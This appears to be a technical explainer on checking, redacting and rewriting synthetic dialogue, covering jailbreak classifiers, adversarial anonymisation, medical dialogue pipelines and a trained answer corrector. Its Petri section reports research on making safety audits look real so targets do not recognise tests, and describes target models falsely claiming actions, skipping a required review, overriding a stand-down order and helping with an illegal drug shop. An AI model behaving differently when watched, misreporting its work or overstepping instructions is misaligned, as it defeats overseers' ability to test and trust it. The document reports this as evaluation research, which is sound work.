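A checker usually rejects sound drafts of some kinds of dialogue more often than others. Suppose that 10% of sound drafts are in a regional dialect, and the checker wrongly rejects 20% of these but only 5% of the rest. Of all sound drafts, the program keeps 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080 in dialect and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 in other varieties. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.855), or about 8.6%.

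The loss grows when the kept dialogues become examples for the next round, as in Synthetic-Persona-Chat. If the generator reproduces the mix of dialects in its examples and the checker stays the same, the dialect's share falls to about 6.2% after three rounds.

A builder who knows the rejection rates can compensate by generating more dialogues in dialect. Starting with 11.7% instead of 10% would leave a 10% share after one round of filtering. The dialect that remains would probably still be weaker than in the original drafts, because the checker is more likely to reject the strongest dialect. The extra conversations that pass may contain only a few regional words.

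Real classifiers can differ by more than this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for Anthropic's Claude models. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. If a builder applied such a filter to a collection with equal numbers of both, the harder questions would fall to about 43% of the collection, and a model trained on it would get a smaller share of advanced chemistry than the builder intended. Larger versions of the classifier generally flagged fewer of these questions wrongly, which suggests that part of the problem was limited knowledge of chemistry.

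To detect such a shift, the builder needs a record of both the rejected and the kept dialogues. The builder can start by comparing the share of dialect dialogues before and after filtering. A drop doesn't prove that the filter is wrongly rejecting dialect, because dialect drafts may contain more faults, so someone who knows the dialect has to read a sample of the rejected ones.

### Blocking a reply in live chat

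Anthropic's newer filter shows that a live check can take little compute when the forbidden content is rare. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's own 2026 account, describes the filter, which is designed to stop jailbreaks, or prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. It mainly targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The filter has two stages. While the generator writes, it produces internal numbers that represent the conversation. A probe, a very small classifier, uses those numbers to screen all traffic with almost no extra computation. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the person's messages together with the reply. This helps because a reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the person's message, which shows that the phrase is code for chemical reagents.

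The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because a flag leads only to a closer check. The average compute used for checking each exchange is *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ is the compute used by the probe, *c*₂ the compute used by the stronger classifier and *q* the share of exchanges the probe sends on. In an invented example, if the probe uses 0.2% as much compute as generating the reply, the stronger classifier uses 40% as much and the probe sends on 2% of exchanges, checking uses an average of 1% as much compute as generating the reply. The drawback is that exchanges the probe misses never reach the stronger classifier.

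| | First generation | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38% more than without the filter | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and estimated the compute required for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports the same refusal rate and one-fortieth of the compute used by a single classifier that reads every full exchange.

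A rate of 0.05% means one wrong refusal in 2,000 harmless queries. A service that receives a million such queries a day would wrongly refuse 500 of them, which is a small number for a service that size. However, the company measured its own product, and the figure doesn't measure the filter's recall on ordinary traffic. Hired attackers made 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, which is strong evidence that it resists deliberate attacks involving this kind of content.

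Other live checks may not achieve the same rates, because few people ask anything close to a question about nerve agents, while almost every patient in a medical chat comes close to asking for advice. The probe also needs access to the generator's internal activations, so a developer who rents the model from another company usually can't add one.

### Checking a reply as it appears

Most chat services stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the generator produces it, so a checker has to work on an unfinished reply.

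AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter streamed responses in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. In the default mode, Bedrock holds back each piece of text until the filter has scanned it. In the other mode, it shows the text immediately and scans it in the background. If the filter finds a problem, it blocks the pieces that follow, but the user has already received the faulty one. Bedrock doesn't support masking private information in this mode, presumably because the user could see the information before it was masked.

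Checking a reply in smaller pieces also lets the person start reading sooner. *SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence at a time and displays it only after it passes, while the generator writes the next. Suppose a reply has ten sentences, and each takes one second to write and 0.4 seconds to check. The first sentence appears after 1.4 seconds and the last after 10.4. If the checker waited for the complete reply, the person would see nothing for about 10.4 seconds.

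A checker that reads each token (a word or part of a word) would react even sooner, but it has to run once per token and often has to judge an unfinished sentence. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies the missing future text as a weakness of token-by-token checks. For example, a medical chatbot might begin a reply with "You should stop taking the tablets" and continue with "only if your doctor agrees". A checker that sees only the opening words may block this harmless reply.

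Similarly, checking one sentence at a time can miss a problem that spans several sentences. A reply might tell the patient that the tablets can cause dizziness, that many people feel better without them, and that missing a few days is usually safe. Together these sentences come close to telling the patient to stop taking the tablets, though none does so alone. By the time the third is generated, the first two are already on the screen.

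One response, used in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), is to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished reply are. This system had higher recall than a comparable system trained to find the point where a reply becomes harmful, and it intervened in time more often. Acting on predictions risks blocking a reply that would have turned out fine.

When the program stops a reply halfway, it also has to choose what to put in the conversation history. If the history keeps the part the person saw, the generator may continue the faulty answer in its next turn. If the history contains only a refusal, the generator has no record of that part and may contradict it. Keeping the visible text with a note that the program stopped the reply avoids both problems, as long as the generator follows the note.

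### Deleting, masking and generalising

Redaction keeps the useful part of a draft, which matters when the fault is a private detail in an otherwise good conversation. Suppose that a client in an invented counselling dialogue writes, "My sister Maya is a nurse in Carlisle." The editor could redact this in three ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "My sister is a nurse." |
| Masking | "My sister [PERSON 1] is a nurse in [CITY 1]." |
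| Generalising | "My sister works in healthcare in a city in the north." |

Deleting a passage leaves text that reads naturally, but later turns can end up referring to something that is no longer there. Masking it with a placeholder preserves the structure and shows readers that something is missing, but the text looks less like real chat, and a model trained on it may start writing placeholders. Generalising the passage keeps more of its meaning, but the editor has to judge how general the new wording needs to be.

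Replacements also have to be consistent across a dialogue. After the client's opening line about Maya, the counsellor asks how long Maya has been silent. The client says the silence began when their cousin Priya told Maya a secret, and that Priya still passes Maya's house near the castle on her way to Scotland, ten miles up the road. The counsellor then asks whether Priya could take Maya a message.

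If the editor redacts each turn separately and numbers the names from one each time, Maya is PERSON 1 in the first two turns but PERSON 2 in the last two, where Priya is PERSON 1. The counsellor then seems to suggest that the sister who refuses to speak should carry a message to somebody else. To prevent this, the program needs a table for the whole dialogue that always gives Maya the same label. The table should also cover nicknames and misspellings.

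The client's second message also reveals the city. A careful editor may have changed "Carlisle" to "a city in the north", but an English city with a castle, ten miles from Scotland, can only be Carlisle. None of those clues repeats a place name the editor has already replaced, and "castle" is harmless on its own. In a stored dataset, the editor can go back and generalise the castle and the road as well, but in live chat the earlier message has already gone out, so the editor can only limit what the next one adds.

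The unredacted draft should stay out of the generator's history too, or the generator may write "Carlisle" again ten turns later.

### What a model can infer from the remaining text

*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) points out that traditional anonymisers often miss clues like the castle, whose meaning depends on context. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably there.

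Their solution is to let one model attack the text while another defends it:

1. An adversary model reads the text and tries to infer personal attributes such as age, job and location, explaining which clues it used.
2. An anonymiser model receives those inferences and removes or generalises the clues.
3. The adversary reads only the new version and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the adversary can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

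This loop measures privacy better than counting removed phrases does. Staab and colleagues give the example of a writer who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and who adds, "Now I am 25". An editor that removes only the second statement removes half of the clues but adds almost no privacy, because the iPhone came out in 2007 and anyone who knows when the comment appeared can still work out the writer's age.

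#### The experiment

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 profiles of real Reddit comments, with human labels for eight attributes. GPT-4 tried to infer the attributes from each version of the text. The baseline was Microsoft's Azure language service, which finds and masks phrases such as names and places.

| Version of the text | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
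| Masked by Azure | 66.3% |
| After three rounds with GPT-4 as anonymiser | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

The loop works much better than masking, but after five rounds GPT-4 could still infer almost half of what it had inferred from the originals. Some of those answers were probably guesses. A model that guesses a writer's sex will often be right by chance, and in one case GPT-4 used a stereotype to conclude from a discussion of lipstick that the writer was a woman. It also reported less certainty in its correct answers after anonymisation. The 41.6% therefore overstates how much evidence remains in the text, although a correct guess can still harm the person it describes.

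The results for location show which details the loop removes best:

| Version of the text | Country inferred | State inferred | City inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked by Azure | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| After one round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| After three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

Almost no cities or states remain, but the country is still easy to infer almost half the time. This is reasonable for most dialogue, since a country contains millions of people. It may not be enough when the dialogue mentions a rare illness or an unusual job, because knowing the country could then narrow the search to a few people.

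GPT-4 anonymised comments less successfully after five rounds without the adversary's feedback than after two rounds with it. Having a model paraphrase the comments worked even less well. It made them less useful and added little privacy, because new wording can express the same revealing facts.

#### How much usefulness is lost

Fifty people rated redacted versions of synthetic comments for readability and for how well they kept the original meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's text averaged 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for Azure's masked text. For meaning, GPT-4 averaged 0.73 and Azure averaged 0.47.

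Each extra round removed more meaning, with the score falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three, while readability stayed at about 0.9. A builder who checks the results by eye could miss this loss, because a heavily redacted comment still reads well. In a counselling dataset, the lost details might include the night shifts or long commute that explain why a client is exhausted.

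Staab and colleagues suggest that masking still suits legal documents and patient records, where readability matters less and the owner wants to be certain that the editor has only covered words up. A model that rewrites freely can't guarantee that.

#### From single comments to dialogue

The Reddit experiment tested what people reveal in their own comments, but in a dialogue the other speaker can also reveal information about them. If the counsellor replies that the floods in Cumbria must have been frightening, redacting only the client's turns does little to hide the client's location.

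Jandaghi and colleagues, who weren't studying privacy, found that a program identified a character's profile statements better from the other speaker's turns than from the character's own. The program saw only one speaker's turns and picked the statements from a list that also contained 25 from other profiles. For the first character, its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57 with the character's own turns and 0.68 with the other speaker's. For the second character, the scores were 0.49 and 0.57. These are invented people making small talk, and shared interests may make them easier to identify from each other's turns. Still, the results are a good reason to give the adversary both sides of the conversation.

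The adversary also has to be strong. GPT-4 was the best model in the 2024 experiment, and much more capable models are available now. Better models should also anonymise better, as Staab and colleagues found when they compared Qwen models of different sizes. Someone redacting dialogue today can therefore benefit from the progress, but the redactions in a public dataset are fixed at release, and anyone with a copy can attack them again with each new model.

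## Rewriting a draft

Rejection and redaction only take text away, so neither can repair a draft that lacks something. If a simulated patient ignores a question about allergies, or an ambulance conversation leaves out a drug the crew gave, the draft needs new text. A fixer can write it but may get it wrong. A rewriting system therefore has to limit what the fixer changes and check the result.

### What the fixer needs to know

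A prompted fixer is an ordinary language model with instructions for repairing text. For the traveller who invented a 14:10 train to York, its prompt might contain:

- the conversation so far, ending with the assistant's question about direct trains
- the draft
- the violation report: "The draft attributes a departure time and a fare to the assistant, who gave neither."
- facts about the traveller, who wants to reach York this afternoon and has no fixed budget
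- an instruction to repair the listed fault, keep the message's purpose and leave everything else alone

Each item prevents a different mistake. Without the conversation, the fixer may cut "direct" because nothing shows that the word answers a question. Without the report, it may polish the style and leave the invented fare in place. Without the facts, it may give the traveller a made-up preference for cheap tickets.

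*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its fixer the same inputs as the ToolTurns fixer, plus a profile of the speaker covering age, symptoms, mood and way of talking. The reports given to the fixer can be as specific as an instruction to resolve a contradiction between turns 3 and 5. The fixer runs at a temperature of 0.1, so a second attempt from the same prompt would produce almost the same text. After a failed repair, another attempt is therefore worth making only with a new report.

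### Five rounds in EMSDialog

Ge and colleagues rewrite whole ambulance conversations, and they settle the facts before they touch the style:

1. A planner lists the topics in order, with the evidence for each from the ambulance report. The program returns the plan for revision until the rule-based checks find no missing terms, invented terms or misplaced topics.
2. A generator turns the plan into dialogue, and the same checks repeat until it passes.
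3. A fixer, which they call the refiner, revises the dialogue to make it sound natural, following an expert's rubric and real examples.
4. The program checks facts, topic order and style, and sends any criticism back to the refiner. This stops when the dialogue passes every check or after five rounds.

Repeating the fact check in step 4 matters because making a line more natural can remove a fact. Repeating it can also make the checks conflict. If the refiner replaces "the patient is combative" with a man shouting at the crew, the style improves, but the term extractor may report "combative" as missing. When the checks conflict, only a limit on the number of rounds is certain to stop the rewriting.

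The team set the limit at five rounds because the first two stages had taken 4.3 on average. If refinement takes about as many, a fair number of dialogues will reach the limit with some criticism unresolved. The last version isn't necessarily the best, since any round can break something that an earlier round got right. A safe fallback is the dialogue from step 2, which may be stiff but has already passed the checks on facts and order.

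Most of the factual repairs are additions. Ge and colleagues found that 98.4% of the medical concepts in plans from a single attempt were correct, but the plans covered only 71.7% of the concepts in the ambulance reports. Human annotators found that the finished dialogues covered 82.8%, so about one concept in six was still missing. Much of the gap comes from concepts the extraction tool missed, as it found only 62.3% of those that people found.

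Some of the criticisms the refiner receives are also wrong. In a manual review of 43 scenarios, 77% of the style checker's criticisms were correct. Some of the others identified a real fault but cited the wrong rule, and about one in six of all criticisms described a fault that wasn't there. One of these was based on a made-up rule that the dispatcher must give the patient's demographics in the first turn. A refiner told to repair every listed fault will rewrite sound lines in response.

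A builder might ask whether all this machinery beats one careful prompt. Ge and colleagues compared it with a single-model method that used the ambulance report, a real example, the professional rules and step-by-step reasoning. A certified emergency-medicine professional judged the same 43 scenarios:

| | Single model with example and rules | EMSDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that sound realistic | 85.6% | 90.9% |
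| Concepts in the dialogue that match the report | 74.9% | 91.1% |
| Concepts in the report that appear in the dialogue | 68.6% | 82.8% |

The gain in realism is modest and is based on one person's judgement. The gain in factual accuracy is much larger. When the team removed parts of the pipeline, they found that the checkers contributed most to factual accuracy, while the refiner mainly improved realism and variety.

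### Revising only the turns that fail

Rewriting a whole conversation can damage lines that were already sound. Li and colleagues avoid this by revising only flagged utterances. In their system, CoRPS-Dial, one model plays a patient with suspected heart disease and another plays the doctor who takes the history. They derived the simulated patients from 256 real consultations in a hospital cardiology department and produced 9,714 synthetic dialogues.

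After a conversation ends, a program uses fixed rules to check for confused roles, skipped or misordered questions, contradictions and text errors. A smaller model, GLM-4-9B, then scores the whole dialogue from 1 to 10 on the same four criteria. The program sends the dialogue for revision if it breaks a rule or its average score is below 7.2.

That threshold is the average score GLM-4-9B gave to the real consultations, so perhaps half of them would fail it. Requiring synthetic dialogues to meet it may penalise the untidiness that real patients bring to a consultation.

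The fixer rewrites a flagged utterance, and the program accepts the new version only if it scores higher than the original. This protects the draft from worse rewrites, but it can also preserve a fault. Suppose a rewrite removes a contradiction about when the chest pain began, but the scorer missed the contradiction and gives both versions an 8. The program then keeps the original, including the contradiction, because the score did not rise. A better rule would accept any rewrite that fixes the violation without lowering the score.

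Editing a finished conversation can also introduce contradictions, because later turns already respond to the original wording. Suppose the patient says in turn 3 that the pain began on Monday, the doctor repeats "since Monday" in turn 4, and the patient says Thursday in turn 5. Changing turn 5 to Monday resolves the contradiction, but changing turn 3 to Thursday creates a new one with the doctor's reply. The fixer in CoRPS-Dial receives the conversation only up to the flagged turn, so the error report has to describe any relevant later turns. ToolTurns avoids the problem by editing each message before anyone replies to it.

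To measure the effect, Li and colleagues generated dialogues without the checks and revisions, and people rated both sets out of 10:

| Quality | Without checks and revision | With checks and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent roles | 8.95 | 9.17 |
| Order and completeness of questions | 9.03 | 9.43 |
| Coherence | 8.71 | 9.17 |
| Basic text quality | 8.92 | 9.56 |

All four scores rose by less than a point. The average turn shrank from 44.4 tokens to 36.5, and the standard deviation of sentence length fell from 159 characters to 64. Much of the revisions' effect probably came from trimming a few extremely long utterances.

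A rewritten dialogue can be better than its draft and still fall short of real speech. When three medical experts scored 50 real and 50 synthetic dialogues, the real ones averaged between 9.67 and 10 on the four qualities and the synthetic ones between 7.51 and 8.49. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V2, gave the two groups much closer scores, 8.78 to 9.18 for the real dialogues and 8.40 to 9.06 for the synthetic ones. A pipeline that uses a model's score to accept rewrites may therefore stop revising long before an expert would. The experts' scores for the synthetic dialogues are also well below those in the table, perhaps because raters are more generous when they have only synthetic dialogues to compare.

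### Training a corrector

A builder can also train a model to rewrite, as Ji and colleagues did with Aligner in 2024. Each training example contains a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The team collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, with people writing about 27% of the corrections. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged, so the training data also included examples that needed no correction.

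The corrector *μ* learns to produce the corrected answer from the question and the original. Training adjusts it to minimise

−E[log *μ*(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*)],

where E is the average over the training examples. The loss is small when the corrector gives a high probability to the reference correction. If it gives a probability of 0.5, the loss for that example is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11.

This also improves the generator and corrector as a pair. Together they can reach *y*꜀ from many different drafts, so the chance of reaching it is at least the chance of doing so through the one draft in the training example:

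*π*′(*y*꜀ | *x*) ≥ *μ*(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) × *π*(*y*ₒ | *x*).

*π* is the generator, and *π*′ is the generator and corrector together. If the generator writes a particular draft 20% of the time and the corrector turns that draft into *y*꜀ 60% of the time, the pair produces *y*꜀ at least 12% of the time. Training the corrector can't change the 20%, but it can raise the 60% and therefore the minimum, so Aligner doesn't need access to the generator's weights.

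Correcting can be easier than answering because the draft already supplies most of the content. The corrector has to learn what tends to be wrong and can copy the rest. To encourage this, Ji and colleagues trained the corrector first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. They also found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that tracked how heavily it edited. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed the amount of editing roughly in proportion, ranging from a near copy to an extensive revision.

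#### Results for different generators

Ji and colleagues tested correctors of three sizes with eleven generators. They report the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost. A result of 20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, so it doesn't mean that the answers became 20% better. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector, with the change in length from a separate analysis:

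| Generator | Empathy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7% | +18.6% | +25.8% | −1.2% | +61% |
| Claude 2 | +90.4% | +58.4% | +30.3% | +2.0% | +239% |
| Alpaca-7B | +99.4% | +34.9% | +47.0% | +11.8% | −1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +95.0% | +5.2% | +2.4% | +9.1% | −26% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness figures come from BeaverTails, one of two question sets. On the other, HarmfulQA, the corrected answers from Llama 2 70B Chat lost more helpfulness comparisons than they won, by 6.6 percentage points.

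The corrector improved the tone and safety of GPT-4's answers but not their truthfulness. This is to be expected of a small model, since softening a reply does not require the knowledge needed to check it. Answers from weaker generators improved more in truthfulness because they contained more errors that a small model could detect.

The corrector seems to have pulled answers towards the style of its training data, since short answers grew and long ones shrank. Claude 2's short answers grew to more than three times their original length, which makes its large gain in helpfulness hard to interpret, because judges often prefer longer answers. People and GPT-4 gave similar ratings when the team compared them on four other generators, which supports using GPT-4 as a judge. But people can prefer longer answers too, and the comparison didn't include Claude 2.

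In one published example, a user complained that their dog had soiled the floor, and Llama 2 70B Chat replied as though it were the dog's worried owner. The corrector rewrote the reply in the assistant's role and offered sympathy. In another published example, a user was proud of a shelf built from odd parts, and the original reply congratulated them and offered help with stability or durability. A larger version of the corrector replaced that offer with an unfounded assurance that the shelf would be sturdy, and added a rambling sentence about offering encouragement.

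Prompting GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers raised their helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for the trained corrector. The trained corrector raised harmlessness more, by 26.9% compared with 15.3%. Training may suit a developer with one stable standard and many replies to correct. There is less evidence for long or multi-party conversations, because Ji and colleagues worked mainly with single questions and answers and left multi-turn dialogue to future research.

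### How much of the text to replace

An editor can change one sentence, rewrite the whole message, or replace it with text that a person has already approved. Suppose someone asks a clinic's chatbot when the clinic opens and mentions a rash. The draft reads, "We open at nine. That sounds like eczema, so try hydrocortisone cream." The second sentence is medical advice, which this chatbot must not give.

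| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Local edit | "We open at nine. A doctor can look at the rash and advise you." |
| Full rewrite | "Thanks for getting in touch! You can see a doctor about your rash any weekday from nine." |
| Approved text | "The clinic is open from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. Please book an appointment for skin problems." |

The local edit leaves the opening time unchanged. The full rewrite reads smoothly, but it adds a claim, "any weekday", that may be false. A full rewrite is still better when the problem affects the whole message, as when a frightened patient talks like a textbook.

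The risk of a harmful collateral change grows with the amount of text the fixer rewrites. Suppose it makes one such change in every 100 turns it rewrites. If it rewrites two turns of a 44-turn consultation, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 2%. If it rewrites all 44, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁴, or about 36%. This calculation assumes that the changes occur independently, and it omits a benefit of full rewrites, which can make distant turns consistent with each other.

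A model can choose a passage from a collection of approved text and leave ordinary code to copy it into the reply, so the model can't alter a dose or an opening time. It can still choose the wrong passage, and the collection may contain nothing suitable, so the program needs a fixed reply for those cases. Someone also has to keep the collection up to date. The method suits a service that answers the same factual questions every day, but it is a poor fit for simulated users and most training dialogue, which need to sound like real people talking.

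### Editing the messages of an AI auditor

Rewriting has a different purpose in safety tests, where a draft's only fault may be that it looks like part of a test. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, one model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The auditor writes the target's background instructions, plays the people the target talks to, and invents the results of the target's tool calls. Researchers then check whether the target did anything harmful or deceptive.

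A target that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make the auditor's messages more convincing. They used 149 scenarios and four targets: Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout, with up to 30 turns per audit. The team compared three conditions:

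- With no editing, the auditor's draft goes straight to the target.
- With the realism filter, which came with an earlier version of Petri, a model scores each draft for realism and asks for a revision if the score is too low.
- With critique refinement, every draft goes through a fixed number of rounds of criticism and revision, whatever its quality.

In the main version of critique refinement, the auditor writes four drafts for each turn. A separate copy of the target criticises each draft, and the auditor revises it. Another copy then compares the old and new versions and keeps whichever looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts are compared in pairs, and the losers dropped, until one is left. This adds up to 31 model calls for one auditor turn: 4 for drafts, 8 for criticisms, 8 for revisions and 11 for comparisons. Only the winning message enters the auditor's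 history.

#### Gains in realism

To measure realism, the team showed one audit and one real conversation to a copy of the target and asked it which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the copy chose the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that it chose audits as often as real conversations.

| Target | Win rate without editing | Win rate with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
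| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The targets also mentioned less often that they might be in a test, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so to begin with. One researcher, who almost never knew which method had produced a transcript, rated this in 65 transcripts that at least one LLM judge had flagged. These ratings were also lower with refinement for every target.

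These are large relative gains, but Opus 4.8 still preferred the real conversation 93% of the time. Some of the remaining clues lie outside the messages. In a separate set of coding scenarios, neither the realism filter nor critique refinement alone raised GPT-5.5's win rate above 1%. Running GPT-5.5 inside a real coding tool raised it to 3%, and adding refinement raised it to 9%.

In the experiments, revising one draft in response to criticism also raised the win rate more than choosing among several drafts. On a subset of the scenarios with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, sixteen rounds of criticism and revision raised it from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight drafts barely changed it. A revision can remove the detail that gave the test away, which a new draft may well repeat.

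Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent a similar amount of computing on longer audits, in which the auditor could go back and try other approaches over 235 turns. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of those attempts had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refinement on the same comparisons. The longer audits were better at finding misbehaviour, though. A team that wants to find as many failures as possible might therefore prefer more attempts, while refinement suits a team that suspects the target behaves well only because it recognises the test.

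#### Different messages, different behaviour

Refinement also changed what the audits tested. The auditor's requests became less openly harmful, built up more slowly and put less pressure on the target. The conversations grew longer, and the share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

LLM judges scored each audit for how concerning the target's behaviour was. The average score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. Transcripts from individual scenarios show why the scores moved in different directions.

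In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. Without editing, the instructions described the market openly and the user bluntly asked for MDMA, and every target refused. After editing, the instructions resembled those of an ordinary online shop, and the user wrote like a customer worried about scams. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them, then stopped itself a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused. Across all the scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a legitimate-looking request or person of this kind in 4 transcripts without editing and 19 with it.

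The longer audits gave Opus 4.8 more work to report on, and it sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. In one audit, the refined instructions required a manager to review reports to senior staff, and Opus 4.8 skipped the review. The unedited instructions didn't require this review, so Opus 4.8 couldn't have broken the rule under those.

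GPT-5.5's lower score came mostly from the loss of dramatic situations. One scenario puts the target in charge of monitoring a power station's emissions. In the unedited audit, GPT-5.5 found that the plant was breaching its limits and misreporting the readings, and it alerted the regulator. It later sent a second alert despite a direct order to stand down. In the refined audit, the plant breached no limit, the manager was reachable and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised a single alert through the authorised channel, but this doesn't show what it would have done under the original pressure.

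Sonnet 4.6's refined audit of the same power station did build up to an emergency, in which emissions exceeded the threshold and no manager could be reached. Sonnet 4.6 notified the regulator. Although both audits started from the same written scenario, they tested the two models in different situations.

#### Keeping an edited test comparable

Sonnet 4.6 may have been less suspicious of the refined audits, but their requests were also easier to mistake for legitimate work. The increase in its score therefore doesn't show how much misbehaviour it had been hiding. To separate the two causes, a researcher could add one obvious sign of a test back to the refined conversation and keep everything else fixed. If the behaviour improved, suspicion would be the likelier explanation.

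Researchers can at least check whether the edited audit still follows its scenario. For GPT-5.5, the average adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Realism still improved when the team counted only scenarios in which refinement had kept close to the original purpose. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour also fell by almost the same amount on the audits that followed their scenarios well, so drift alone doesn't explain that drop. However, humans have not validated the judges' ratings of realism, adherence or concerning behaviour.

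The critiques caused the audits to drift from their purpose. In a test on ten scenarios, the team replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in each role in turn, and the audits returned to their purpose only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques took the scenario's specific aim into account, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also often wrote a full replacement message for the auditor to paste in, but forbidding this didn't help. These results suggest that the report given to a fixer should restate the purpose of the message as well as what is wrong with it.

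Using the target as critic also lets each model influence its own test, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. A model could in principle deliberately steer the auditor away from a difficult test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such steering, but they didn't investigate it in depth. Using a single outside critic for every target would make the tests more alike and remove that opportunity, but it might miss details that only the target would flag as suspicious.

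## Recording and measuring edits

A rewritten line usually reads well, which makes a bad edit hard to spot. To tell whether the second model repaired a fault, reworded a sound draft or dropped something important, a reviewer has to compare the line with the draft, so the program needs to save the draft.

### A record of one edit

Suppose a model plays a guest who is booking a hotel room. For one of the guest's turns, the program might save this record:

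| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Position | Dialogue 412, guest's third turn |
| Assistant's last message | "I have a double at the front and a twin at the back. Which would you like?" |
| Draft | "The twin, please. You said breakfast is included, so book it for Friday." |
| Violation report | Hallucination: the assistant has not mentioned breakfast |
| Fixer's first attempt | "The twin, please. Since breakfast is included, book it for Friday." (failed a second check for the same fault) |
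| Final text | "The twin, please. Is breakfast included?" |
| Difference | Removed: "You said breakfast is included, so book it for Friday." Added: "Is breakfast included?" |
| Attempts | 2 |
| Models and temperatures | Generator: model A, 0.8. Checker: model B, 0. Fixer: model B, 0.1 |
| Prompt versions | Generator 7, checker 12, fixer 5 |

The final text looks like an ordinary reply. Only the draft shows that the guest also asked for a booking on Friday and that the editor removed this request along with the invented claim. The assistant then has to ask for the date, so the edit adds an exchange to the test.

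If the program had kept only the final text, nobody would notice the slip. The builder would also be unable to answer several other questions:

- **How often does the generator go wrong?** If the finished dialogues improve after an update, the cause could be a better generator or an editor that now does more of the work.
- **Which repairs are worth making?** Answering this requires the violation report for each edit, so that someone can compare the results for different faults.
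- **Which dialogues did a bad prompt affect?** If version 12 of the checker's prompt left out a rule by accident, the builder can recheck only the turns with that version number.
- **Which turns were difficult?** A draft that passes after several rejections is more likely to be a miss than one that passes at once.

The program should keep records of accepted drafts too, because any misses are among them.

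A full record of redactions preserves the private details that the editor removed. A builder can store the unredacted drafts separately, limit access to a few people and delete the drafts after an audit. The remaining record can still include the type of detail removed, its position and the replacement.

### How AnthroDial records failures

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AnthroDial, a framework that generates private text chats in Chinese between invented characters and keeps unusually detailed records of them. At each step, a model writes a message, chooses how long to wait before sending it and decides whether to stay silent. If the other character's message arrives before the draft is sent, the model receives its draft again and can keep, revise or replace it. For each call, the program saves the full prompt, any earlier unsent draft and the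 model's output.

When a dialogue ends, the program looks for fatal faults. These include a character who mentions being an AI, repeats an earlier message exactly or claims to be sitting next to the other person in a remote chat. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then works through a list of yes-or-no checkboxes. Some apply to each message and others to the whole dialogue. The program converts the answers into an average message score and a dialogue score, both from 0 to 1, and accepts the dialogue only if it meets three conditions:

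- It has no fatal fault.
- Its dialogue score is exactly 1.0.
- Its average message score is above 0.9.

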